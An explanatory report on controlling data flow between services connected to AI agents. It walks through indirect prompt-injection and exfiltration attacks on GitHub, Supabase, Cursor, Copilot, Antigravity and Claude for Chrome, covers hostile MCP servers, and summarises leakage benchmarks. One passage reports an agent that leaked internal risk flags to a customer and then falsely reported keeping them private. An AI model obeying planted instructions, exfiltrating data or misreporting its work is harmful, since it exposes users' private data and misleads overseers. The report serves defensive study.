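# Restricting data flow between services connected to one AI agent

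## How an agent mixes data from several services

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that can call tools and act on their results. A tool is a function that another program makes available to the model. It might search a mailbox, query a database, open a web page or change a file in a code repository. People connect several services to one agent because ordinary tasks often need more than one. Answering a customer's complaint, for example, may require reading an email, looking up an order and sending a reply. These connections also let data move in ways nobody intended. Text on a web page can influence what the agent does in a mailbox, and the agent can send a private record outside a company by including it in a web search. Restricting data flow means deciding which of these movements to allow and enforcing that decision with something more reliable than the model's judgement.

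### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model writes a structured request, and ordinary software runs the operation and returns the result. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize the recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager.

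1. The application places the request in the context, which is all the text the model sees when it chooses its next step. The developer's standing instructions and a description of every available tool are there too.
2. The model outputs a tool call, consisting of the name of the mail-search tool and the search terms.
3. The application runs the search and appends the emails it finds to the context.
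4. The application sends the enlarged context back to the model. The model outputs another call, this time to the tool that sends mail, with the manager's address and the finished summary as arguments.
5. The application sends the mail and appends a confirmation. The model then writes a closing message to the user, and the loop ends.

Text that has entered an agent's context tends to stay there. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, builds each new prompt by adding the latest output to the end of the previous prompt, which it keeps word for word. A single user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls, and their results remain in the context when the user asks for something else. Once the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with something shorter that preserves the substance. In an early version, the model wrote this replacement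 as a summary. Such a summary makes it even harder to tell which tool a statement came from.

Anything in the context can also end up in any later call. The model composes a call's arguments from the whole context, and the call doesn't record which earlier message a given phrase came from. If the mail search in the example returned a message about someone's salary, a line from it could be included in the summary, and the mail-sending tool would have no way to detect it.

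### Several servers, one context

For a while, an agent's developer usually chose its tools. Users now make much of that choice through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting an agent's client to tool servers run by different providers. The US National Security Agency's guidance sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes the protocol as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (July 2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits and over 950 servers in Claude's directory.

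The host is the application that the user sees, such as Claude Desktop. It runs one client for each server, and each client talks only to that server. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation (2026), the host combines the tool lists of all connected servers into a single registry, which it shows to the model. In Bolin's example from Codex, a weather tool from an outside server is in the same list as the built-in tool for running commands on the user's computer. Codex confines only its built-in command tool to a sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to files and the network, so outside servers have to supply their own safeguards.

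MCP keeps servers separate. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host holds the history and enforces these boundaries. But the host then passes that history to the model, where results from the weather server and a bank's server appear in the same stream of text, no longer separated. The protocol does not prescribe how applications manage the context, so the host decides what to do at that point.

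The text also arrives without a reliable record of its origin. In the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the sample result of a weather query is a few lines of plain text marked as text. A server may add its name, but according to the protocol's *Overview* (2026), that name is self-reported and unverified, and applications should not base security decisions on it. The host could record which connection delivered each result, but this would identify only the server, not the author of the text. A mail server, for example, delivers notes from the user's manager and from a stranger through the same connection. Similarly, in the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out for developers, a tool result goes back to the model in a message with the role "user". An identification number ties the result to its call, but no field records who wrote the text.

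In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) examined an early version of the specification and found no isolation boundaries between servers and no tracking of where text in the context came from. They grant that this was a deliberate choice. People install several servers so that an agent can, for example, read a configuration file through one and then query a database through another, and full isolation would prevent this. They object that users get no chance to agree to the exchange. The protocol's maintainers recommend that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, they also concede that the protocol itself cannot enforce consent or privacy.

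### Who may read and who may write

A trust boundary separates parties or systems that differ in who may read or write data. Data is confidential if only certain people may read it. It has high integrity if it comes from a trusted source, and low integrity if an attacker could have written it. Costa and colleagues contrast a corporate database, whose contents are confidential and trusted, with the public web, whose contents are neither. Data can also have only one of these properties, as in a mailbox, where messages are confidential but an attacker could have written some of them.

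| Service | Who may read its contents | Who may write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate database | Employees | Employees |
| Mailbox | Its owner | Anyone who has the address |
| Company's public website | Anyone | A few employees |
| Public discussion forum | Anyone | Anyone with an account |

An agent crosses the boundary between two services whenever it reads from one and acts on the other. An agent that can read the customer database but cannot send anything out can still tell an employee what that employee was already entitled to know. An agent that can post on a public forum without access to private records may post something embarrassing, but it cannot reveal a customer's address. If one agent has both permissions, a single bad call can publish the database, even though an administrator reviewing each permission separately would have had good reason to approve it.

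Reading the web and paying bills on the user's instructions are harmless separately, but an agent that does both may let a web page influence a payment.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,360 publicly available MCP servers, which offered 12,230 tools, for tools that could be combined to cause harm. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, human reviewers checked the sorting, and the team then ran the suspicious tools in working agents to see what they could do. This confirmed 1,062 tools, from 370 servers (27.2% of the sample). Of these tools, 487 could bring in text from outside, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. All but 19 had exactly one of these abilities, and only two had all three. A reviewer who checked only whether each tool could carry out a complete theft by itself would therefore pass all but two. These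 figures show how many such tools exist, but give little indication of how often they are combined in attacks.

### Instructions hidden in data

An attacker can remotely make an agent combine data from several services through indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads so that it acts for the attacker. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Willison distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users try to persuade a model to break its own rules. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim and may never see the injected text.

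Zhao and colleagues describe a case with three honest servers, for social media, local files and email. The user asks for recent posts about a security conference. An attacker has published a post that mentions the conference and contains instructions for any AI assistant to run a "routine diagnostic" by reading a certain configuration file and emailing its contents to the attacker's address. The social media tool returns this post with the others. The model then calls the file tool, which returns the configuration file with the user's access keys in it, and uses the mail tool to send the file's contents to the attacker, who could not have read the file through the social media server alone. If the host runs tool calls without asking the user, the user sees only a list of posts.

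Willison argues that models obey instructions in a stranger's post because following instructions in text is what makes them useful, and they cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are following once all the text is in one sequence. Developers have tried to fix this by tagging each message with its role (user, tool and so on) and training models to give tool results less authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models represent these roles internally and found that a passage's style outweighs its tag, so text that sounds like the user is represented as the user's even inside a tool result. In the paper's tests, crude injections mostly failed, but ones that imitated the model's own reasoning often succeeded. Training has evidently helped, but role tags make a poor security boundary because the model can disregard them.

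Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. A mailbox provides the first two, because it holds the owner's correspondence and accepts mail from strangers. A tool that can both read and send mail therefore has all three. Data can also leak without a message being sent, because a request to load an image, or a link that the user clicks, can carry stolen text in its address. Willison thinks people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding the full combination.

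This is a good test for only one kind of harm, data theft. An agent that reads untrusted invoices and can pay them is exposed even if it holds no secrets, because the attacker wants the money. The risk is that untrusted text can influence a consequential action, meaning a tool call with significant effects, such as sending, paying, deleting or publishing. An agent that has private data and a way to send it out can also leak that data by mistake, without reading any untrusted content.

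### Attackers, bad servers and blunders

Zhao and colleagues describe an attack in which hostile content reaches the agent through a legitimate service, while all the software involved works as its makers intended. The attacker cannot tamper with the host, the model, any server or the network traffic, and does not need to know which files or tools the victim has. The attacker only needs to place text where the agent will read it and own an address that can receive the stolen data.

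A hostile tool server is a connected server that an attacker runs or has taken over. It controls every result it returns and the descriptions of its tools, which enter the context before any tool has run. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) describes the theft of banking data through a weather server that has no direct access to the banking server but can instruct the AI to query it. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides to learn how bad servers reach users, and found that 73% told readers to run code straight from GitHub without checking its integrity. They also tested agents with one server under an attacker's control. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when that server was the only one, and 78.3% of the time when it was one of five. The models date from 2024, so these rates are probably out of date, but it makes sense that a bad server could do more when the agent has more connections.

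Many defences do not cover servers that plant instructions in their tool descriptions. Costa and colleagues, for example, treat tool descriptions as trusted, so their guarantees do not extend to such servers.

An agent can send data to the wrong place by mistake, without any attacker involved. Costa and colleagues point out that models misread users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy, and that the consequences can be much like those of an attack. For example, an agent might copy a customer's details into a public bug report because they seemed relevant to the bug. A filter that searches for malicious instructions would miss this because there are none to find, but a rule about where customer details may go would stop the report whatever the cause.

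Much of the measured evidence on defences comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) with 97 user tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. They combined these tasks with 27 attacker goals, planted as injections in the data that tools return, to make 629 test cases; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 now. Ordinary code then checks the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The tools themselves are never malicious, so a good score is evidence that a defence works against hostile content, but almost no evidence that it works against hostile servers.

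## Attacks that use one service to steal from another

### A public issue and a private repository

In 2025, researchers showed that a stranger could obtain a developer's private code through GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub stores code in public and private repositories, and outsiders can usually file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public one. As Willison describes the attack, the attacker files an issue that contains instructions, and the developer's agent reads it. The agent then reads the developer's private repositories and copies what it finds into a pull request (a proposed change to the code). If the pull request is on a public repository, anyone can read it, including the attacker.

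The attacker had the developer's agent open a private repository using the developer's own permissions, so GitHub's access controls did not fail. Isolating GitHub from the developer's other services would not have helped either, because the trust boundary was between two repositories on GitHub, and one server supplied the hostile text, the private data and the channel for sending that data out.

Accounts differ on whether anyone used this path to steal. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, describes it as an attack that took place in early 2025, with malicious files rather than issues as the way in. Willison, writing in June 2025, lists it among the exploits that researchers report against production systems. Willison's account seems more likely to be right, because he wrote it within weeks of the disclosure, while *MCP-38* names no victim and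 accepts laboratory demonstrations as evidence for including a threat.

According to Willison, vendors usually respond to such reports by blocking the ways an agent can send data out, so that an agent that still obeys a stranger's instructions can't leak anything. This is awkward for a code host, because proposing changes sends data out and is one of the main reasons to connect an agent to it.

### Support tickets that reach databases and code

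Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2025) recounts a similar scenario from General Analysis, which examined the MCP server of the database provider Supabase. A company keeps its customers' support tickets in a database. A developer asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to list the latest tickets, one of which contains an attacker's instructions. The agent reads a private table of access tokens, which let other software into the company's accounts, and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker can read this message because they opened the ticket.

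Supabase can limit which rows of a table each user may see, but the agent in this scenario used a service account that bypasses those limits. This gave the agent far more authority than the customer whose message it was reading. Supabase's documentation recommends connecting agents in read-only mode and to a single project. Read-only mode would have stopped this theft because the agent couldn't have written to the ticket. But the agent could still have read the tokens, and if it also had a browser, it could have sent them out that way. A read-only agent also can't answer tickets or correct records, which some users will want.

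Zenity Labs demonstrated a longer route, again with Cursor. The attacker emails a company's support address, which feeds into Zendesk, the support system. An automatic connection turns the email into a ticket in Jira, where the developers track their work. When a developer asks Cursor to look at the ticket, the agent searches the code repository for a credential, then requests a web page from the attacker's server with the credential in the address. According to Willison, this worked at least some of the time.

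Cursor called the problem a known issue and advised users to review each MCP server and connect only those that access trusted content. A careful developer could follow this advice and still have data stolen, because Jira looks like an internal system and the developer may not know that a colleague has set it up to copy in strangers' emails. Marking everything in Jira as trusted would have been wrong for this ticket. To mark it correctly, Jira would have had to receive the mark from Zendesk along with the email.

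### An unread email in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses a user's mail, documents and meetings to answer questions, so it routinely reads strangers' messages alongside company secrets. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) reported that Aim Labs found a way to extract data from Copilot with an email. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the message or click on anything.

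Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how a single email got past several protections in turn. It evaded a classifier meant to detect injections, then a filter that removes links, and finally a browser rule limiting where content may load from, because the rule allowed a Microsoft Teams address that could relay the request. Reddy and Gujral call this the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in use, not that criminals had used it.

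The same team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as zero-click chains that turn emails into data theft. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), all three begin the same way. The attacker's email sits unread until the user asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot then retrieves the email while searching for relevant material, follows the instructions in it and gathers confidential information. The three chains differ in how they send that information out.

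| What Copilot produced | What sent the data out | Date of Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|
| An image address in its answer | Bing, when the user's browser loaded the image | 15 November 2026 |
| A link inside a saved Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file | Microsoft's background processing of the file | 11 November 2026 |
| Python code | The code itself, from a sandbox meant to have no network access | 17 September 2026 |

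Microsoft's injection detector stopped none of the three. Microsoft's documentation describes the sandbox as blocking outgoing traffic, but the code's request went through, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Microsoft rated this flaw critical and fixed it at most about seven weeks after the report. The other two exits stayed open for at least 83 days after Cato reported them. All the fixes are on Microsoft's servers, so customers have nothing to install. Cato knows of no customers affected.

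The chain that used saved files would be hard to catch by checking only what Copilot does. Copilot saved a document to the company's own OneDrive or SharePoint storage, which is ordinary, and another Microsoft process made the outgoing request, possibly after the chat had ended. A rule about confidential data would have to still apply to the data in the saved file when the other process opened it.

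Copilot could already leak data through images in 2025. It has since gained more abilities, and Faisal points out that each new one became another way for data to leave. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes another attack chain against Copilot, disclosed in June 2026, that could expose sign-in codes, emails and meeting details after the victim clicked once. Microsoft can close each route that someone reports, but this gives little assurance about unreported ones.

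### Agents that work in the browser

In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated a theft through Antigravity, a Google code editor whose agent can operate a browser. The hostile text was on a web page presented as a guide to integrating business software. After reading it, the agent collected code and cloud credentials from the developer's project and sent them to the attacker by opening the attacker's page at a web address that contained them.

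As Willison recounts, Antigravity had two safeguards that should have prevented this. Its file-reading tools blocked access to the file containing the credentials, so the model used the command line, where the block did not apply. Its browser could visit only approved sites, but Google's default list included a public service where anyone can set up a page and see the requests sent to it. Google listed such leaks as known issues it was working to fix.

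In July 2026, a flaw was disclosed in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Manifold Security found that another extension able to run scripts on Claude's website could start one of nine preset tasks by faking a mouse click (The Hacker News, 2026). Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups the flaw with three other disclosures from about ten days that month, and Adversa AI lists ChatGPT's connectors and the poisoning of agents' memory among the subjects.

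By default, Claude for Chrome asks the user for approval before reading anything, but it does not ask if the user has turned on "Act without asking". Manifold therefore rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with that setting on. Manifold demonstrated only the trigger, not a way for the data to reach the attacker, so it showed unauthorized access but not a complete theft.

Anthropic had already restricted outside callers to the nine tasks in May, in response to an earlier attack called ClaudeBleed. In that attack, LayerX used an extension with no permissions of its own to give Claude arbitrary prompts and make it act in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. Anthropic later closed Manifold's report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem, but the current version on 14 July, 1.0.80, still accepted the fake click.

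In the attack Manifold found, the attacker forges the user's decision to run one of Anthropic's own prompts. Manifold classifies this as indirect prompt injection, which is a poor fit because nobody plants any text. The forged request looks like the user's, so it gets around any defence that starts by trusting the user's request. A more resistant model would not help either, because the bug is in the extension. Manifold got the same result with Opus, Sonnet and Fable selected.

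### Safe-looking ways out

Willison recounts two further demonstrations that show how hard it is to list every way data can leave an agent. In one, a PDF with hidden text could get the agent in Notion 3.0, a version of the workspace software, to read a list of clients and their revenue, then pass the list to its web search tool as part of an address. Every search sends its query somewhere, although most people would class a search tool as a way of bringing information in. As a short-term fix, Willison suggested stopping the tool from accepting web addresses.

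In the Salesforce case, the text arrived through a web form where prospective customers leave their details. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent about the entry, the agent collected the email addresses of other prospects and put them in the web address of an image. Salesforce allowed images only from trusted sites, but the domain name of one of those sites had expired, and the researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected its list of trusted sites and added a mechanism to stop the agent from producing links to untrusted ones.

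In the EchoLeak, Antigravity and Salesforce cases, the data left through an address the vendor had approved. Approval lists are still useful, but each approved address has to be safe against deliberate misuse, and someone has to keep checking that it still is.

Anthropic took a stricter approach with the web-fetching tool it released to developers in September 2025. The software around the model fetches an address only if it appeared earlier in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in search results. This blocks the usual technique of attaching stolen data to an address, even if an injection persuades the model to try it. However, Willison notes that applications often paste untrusted text into the "user" message, and the tool accepts any address there. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and recommends the tool only for trusted environments or data that isn't sensitive.

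### A hostile server next to an honest one

None of the connected services in these cases was malicious. In *Trivial Trojans*, however, a malicious weather server obtained a banking server's data by instructing the model to request it.

Shen and colleagues explain that a server in this position has so much influence because the model chooses tools by their descriptions, which are free text that the protocol does not validate and most monitoring systems do not display. A user may approve the weather server because its one tool only reports the weather, without seeing the sentences in the tool's description that affect how the model uses the bank's tools.

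The banking server cannot detect the attack by checking credentials, because the request for account data comes from the user's own client with the user's own authorization, as a legitimate request would. Unlike in the Copilot attacks, the attacker doesn't need to find a separate way to get the data out. The operator of a server receives the arguments of every call to its tools, including a bank balance if the model puts one into a weather query.

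Reviewing a server before installing it gives limited protection. Shen and colleagues describe the "rug pull", in which a server behaves well during review and changes afterwards. They also note that the protocol does not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, so one server can pose as another. Users have reported poisoned tool descriptions in two public server directories, Smithery and Glama. This suggests the problem exists outside laboratories, though a poisoned description alone is not evidence that anyone lost data.

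Some hostile servers can bypass the model. A flaw in mcp-remote, a software package for connecting to remote servers, allowed a malicious server to run commands on the user's computer during sign-in. Shen and colleagues estimate that it affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments. Restricting what data the agent may send to each service does not stop this kind of attack, which calls for ordinary software security.

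### Why a low success rate is not a guarantee

Developers train models to resist injections, and tests often measure the success rate per attempt, but an attacker can make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a rate of 1%, ten attempts give the attacker about a 10% chance, 100 attempts give 63%, and 300 give 95%. At 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 63%, but sending 1,000 emails costs very little. An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. A message that works on 1% of recipients would succeed about 100 times if sent to 10,000 people.

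Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. Resending a failed message to the same model may not help the attacker much. But an average success rate of 1% could mean either that every injection works one time in 100 or that one injection in 100 works every time. The second case is much worse, because an attacker who finds the injection that works can keep using it until somebody notices.

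The rate also depends on who wrote the injections, as tests by Ye and colleagues showed. A model could score well on a benchmark of crude injections even if a more skilled attacker could still steer it. AgentDojo has a related limitation when developers run its cases as a fixed set, because the injections do not change in response to the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, sees what fails and tries something else. Zenity's researchers did this on a small scale when they disguised the credential they were after, because models often refuse to steal one that they recognize.

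To interpret an attack success rate for any current model, a reader needs to know how many tries the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, which safeguards were running and what counted as success. An agent that obeys an injection but cannot send data out fails a test of resistance, even though the attacker gets no data. In the Claude for Chrome case, the model could have resisted every injection and still read the user's mail for the wrong party.

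Willison regards even 99% protection as a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He disagrees with *The Economist*, which had argued that AI engineers should work more like Victorian bridge builders, who built in extra strength because they could not trust the quality of their iron. Willison thinks this is the wrong model for security because bridge builders did not face an attacker searching for the weakest point. The EchoLeak email supports his view, since its designers chained several bypasses so that one message would get past every layer of defense.

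Extra layers of defense are still useful because they make attacks harder, and some limit the damage without having to detect anything. For coding agents, Willison recommends using only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief can't do much with them. Multiplying the failure rates of several layers gives a very low overall rate, but this assumes that the layers fail independently, and a skilled attacker will try to make them fail together.

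### Demonstrations and actual theft

A demonstration shows that an attack was possible in a particular version of a product, but not how many people have lost data that way. The researchers usually choose the target, set up the victim's account and ask the question that makes the agent read the hostile text. They also tend to publish the attempts that worked. None of the cases traced here is a confirmed theft from a real victim, except possibly the GitHub case, if Shen and colleagues are right about it.

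The number of demonstrations does show that the weakness is common. Willison's list of affected systems, which runs from April 2023 to June 2025, has 17 entries, including products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published a new report every day on a range of AI tools, which he could hardly have done if the flaws were rare. Willison observes in *The Summer of Johann* that all of these attacks started by exposing a model to untrusted content. But the number of flaws a full-time researcher finds depends on the researcher's effort, and it doesn't show how often thieves use them, since thieves may have easier ways to steal.

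Official records don't show how many of these flaws exist. The Hacker News found no entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities for either flaw that Manifold reported. Google told one researcher that a leak through images in Antigravity was intended behaviour. It also excluded known leaks from its bug bounty, which gives researchers less reason to report them.

The lack of known victims is also weak evidence that there are none. In the ReLeak attacks, the user never opens the email, and part of the outgoing traffic comes from Microsoft's own services. In the GitHub and Supabase cases, the logs would show an agent reading data it was allowed to read. A company might learn of such a theft only when someone used the stolen data, and even then it could have trouble tracing the loss to an agent. Vendors are better able to find past thefts, because once they know of a route by which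 data can leave, they can search their records for earlier traffic through it.

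## Leaks that happen without an attacker

Agents have leaked data from hundreds of companies with no attacker involved. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reported that coding agents had put more than 13,000 internal images into public GitHub repositories, where the security company Glow found them. Some showed customer records and unreleased features.

*Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains how this happened. Developers had asked their agents to change software and show reviewers screenshots from before and after the change. GitHub's command-line program could add text to a pull request but not attach an image. A person would drag the image into a browser window, which an agent working in a terminal can't do. The agents instead created public repositories, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them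 from the private pull requests. In 93% of cases the repository was under an employee's personal account, so a company that checked only its own repositories would have missed it.

Glow's count shows that such leaks happen in practice, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar requests agents handled safely. Researchers can measure rates in controlled tests, but only for tasks they have invented.

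### Planted credentials in routine work

In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents copy credentials across a boundary during ordinary tasks. They filled a workspace with files, database tables and web pages containing fake passwords, access keys and similar values, each a unique string that served as a marker. The agent could use eight MCP servers, none of them malicious, for files, version control, a database, a knowledge graph, shell commands, a browser, web page fetching and the time.

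For each run, the test software reset the workspace, gave the agent a task and recorded every tool call. A program then checked whether a marker the agent had read in one place appeared in something it later wrote elsewhere, such as a file, a database or a shell command. This is a simple form of taint tracking, which follows marked data as software copies it and passes it on. The check needs no human judgement or knowledge of what happened inside the model.

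Of the 147 tasks, 108 gave the agent an opportunity to move a credential along one of nine routes, for example from a configuration file into a script. Another 27 covered the same routes but did not direct the agent towards sensitive files, and 12 were controls. Each of five models did 723 runs, for a total of 3,615. Some runs used a second set of fake credentials to check that the results did not depend on particular strings. On the 108 tasks, GPT-5.4 copied credentials in 25.9% of runs with the first set and 20.4% with the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

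### Copying that the task requires

Some instructions require the agent to copy credentials. If the user says "Copy everything to project_beta/, preserving the directory structure", an agent that leaves them out has disobeyed. If the user wants a summary, a report or a script, the agent can usually produce it without them. Before running any experiment, Li and colleagues labelled every task by whether it required copying credentials. In the main workspaces, GPT-5.4 copied credentials in 81.0% of runs where the task required it and in 13.5% of runs where it did not. Only the avoidable copying reflects badly on the agent, but a company may need to prevent both kinds.

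| Model | Runs that completed the task | Runs with avoidable copying |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.1% | 36.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 92.2% | 41.3% |

The completion rates cover all tasks in the main workspaces, but the last column covers only tasks that did not require copying. Completion is a poor guide to how carefully a model handles secrets. MiniMax-M2.7 completed the most tasks and copied the most credentials, while GPT-5.2 came second on completion and copied the fewest.

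The line between required and avoidable copying is sometimes debatable. One task classed as avoidable is to write a handoff document with everything a replacement needs to know, which may well include a password. Two outside annotators later labelled the 147 tasks independently and agreed with each other on 138.

### Differences between routes

The share of runs in which GPT-5.4 moved a credential ranged from zero to about three quarters, depending on where the data came from and where it went.

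| Route | All runs | Copying required | Copying avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser to local storage | 74.4% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Through several systems in turn | 46.2% | 100% | 12.5% |
| File to file | 30.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Database to file or knowledge graph | 28.2% | 100% | 15.2% |
| Configuration to script | 20.5% | No such tasks | 20.5% |
| Version history to file | 15.4% | 100% | 8.3% |
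| File or database to shell command | 12.8% | No such tasks | 12.8% |
| File to documentation | 2.6% | No such tasks | 2.6% |
| Incidental exposure | 0% | No such tasks | 0% |

All five models leaked secrets often through the browser route (66.7% to 92.3% of runs) and rarely through incidental exposure (at most 5.1%), though the exact percentages are uncertain because each route had only 39 runs. In the incidental tasks, the agent did work such as writing tests in a project that also contained secrets. Having a secret nearby was evidently not enough to make these models copy it.

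In one browser task, the user asked for a monitoring report based on an administration page. GPT-5.4's report included the page's database password and a service token in all three runs. Li and colleagues suggest that web pages lead to leaks because they mix credentials with the information the user wants. A database query can leave out the column of keys, but a browser returns the whole page, so the model has to remove the keys itself.

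Some browser cases are less serious. When the user asked for a status report on a project dashboard, the only marker that GPT-5.4 copied in every run was the administrator's email address. This counted as a leaked credential, although many companies would accept it in a report.

### Detailed instructions and a guard

Li and colleagues then tried adding instructions to the prompt. The mildest was a general reminder about privacy, and the next named the types of value to redact. The most detailed also explained how data crosses boundaries and gave examples of safe reports. With the detailed version, GPT-5.4's avoidable copying fell from 13.9% of runs to 0.3% (a single run). In the monitoring task, the rules on what to redact were enough to stop the copying in all three runs, and the agent still completed the task.

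The instructions worked less well for models other than GPT-5.4. In one of the workspaces, the researchers compared three models on required and avoidable copying together. The detailed instructions reduced the combined rate from 24.3% to 1.9% for GPT-5.4, from 47.2% to 12.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 50.9% to 26.9% for MiniMax-M2.7. The general reminder had no effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and little on MiniMax-M2.7.

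GPT-5.4's completion rate stayed at about 80%, but the published counts imply that required copying also fell, from 48 of 60 runs to 8. In many runs, the user had asked for a full copy and probably got one without the credentials, and a backup without its keys could fail when somebody needs it. The completion check would not have caught this, because it tested only whether the requested file existed and whether the agent had read the source.

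A guard outside the model does not depend on the model following instructions. In a small trial with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Li and colleagues tested software that redacts marked values at the write call, before they reach their destination. The trial covered only the browser route, with 39 pairs of runs. The share of runs that leaked a credential fell from 79.5% to 51.3%, and task completion did not fall measurably.

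This is a modest result for a guard that had an exact list of the strings to look for. One reason may be that the guard did not mark results from the web-fetching tool. In an earlier, larger comparison, credentials had also entered through that tool, and all the remaining leaks were on the browser route. The drop in that comparison was much larger, from 40.1% to 4.7%, but most of the paired runs also had different prompts, so the guard may not account for all of it. In a previous version of the paper, Li and colleagues claimed that a simulated guard had eliminated unsafe writes for four of the five models, but they have withdrawn that claim because they found nothing that reproduces it.

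The search for exact strings misses credentials that the agent has encoded or paraphrased. The researchers had a language model review 150 runs in which the search had found nothing. The model flagged 12. Four of these exposed part of a secret's value, and eight only named a type of secret or its location. A more serious limitation is that the benchmark counts data moving to another place without checking whether more people can read it there. A key that moves from an internal web page to a local database may have no new readers.

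### Disclosure to the wrong people

In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea gave three unnamed models 12 routine tasks, such as processing refunds and publishing help articles, and checked who received the data. Each institute built its own version of the test. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the version and the set of tasks.

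In one task, the agent had to move configuration files from a private code repository to a public one, leaving out the production secrets. Two of the models met every criterion for correctness, but no model handled the data safely in more than 10% of runs. A run counted as unsafe if it broke any safety rule, so some unsafe runs may have exposed an internal server address rather than a key.

Agents sometimes leaked information even when they knew the rule against it. In a refund case, an agent correctly reasoned that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags, but then listed them in its message to the customer. It afterwards reported that it had kept the flags private, so a company relying on the agent's own account would have recorded the case as a success.

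Models newer than those in *MCPHunt* also disclose data. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) tested eight of them on 936 tasks involving applications such as email, calendars and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asks for a candidate update, and the agent sends the hiring manager a background-check record as well. The share of tasks with at least one improper disclosure ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are high partly because the researchers worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only those on which another agent had already leaked something.

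In the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of tasks when it ran in Claude Code and on 43.6% in OpenClaw, another program for running agents, so the leak rate depends on the software as well as the model. The type of data mattered even more. On average, agents disclosed 17.1% of the protected credit-card details but 84.7% of the personal preferences. Tests such as *MCPHunt*, which look mainly for credentials, therefore probably understate how often agents disclose other private information.

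### Inferring secrets from harmless facts

In all these tests, the sensitive information was already written down somewhere, but an agent can also disclose something that none of its sources contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to prepare a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar has a matching lunch, the contact list identifies the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history includes a query about whether non-compete agreements are valid. The agent concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and includes this in the report to the employee's manager.

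The researchers built a benchmark of such cases, TOP-Bench. Each case has a user's request *I*, a set of tool results and a conclusion *S* that the task does not need. It must meet three conditions:

- *S* is sensitive.
- No single tool result, taken together with *I*, supports *S*.
- Some combination of at least two results, taken together with *I*, does support *S*.

Language models judged whether these conditions held, and people reviewed a sample.

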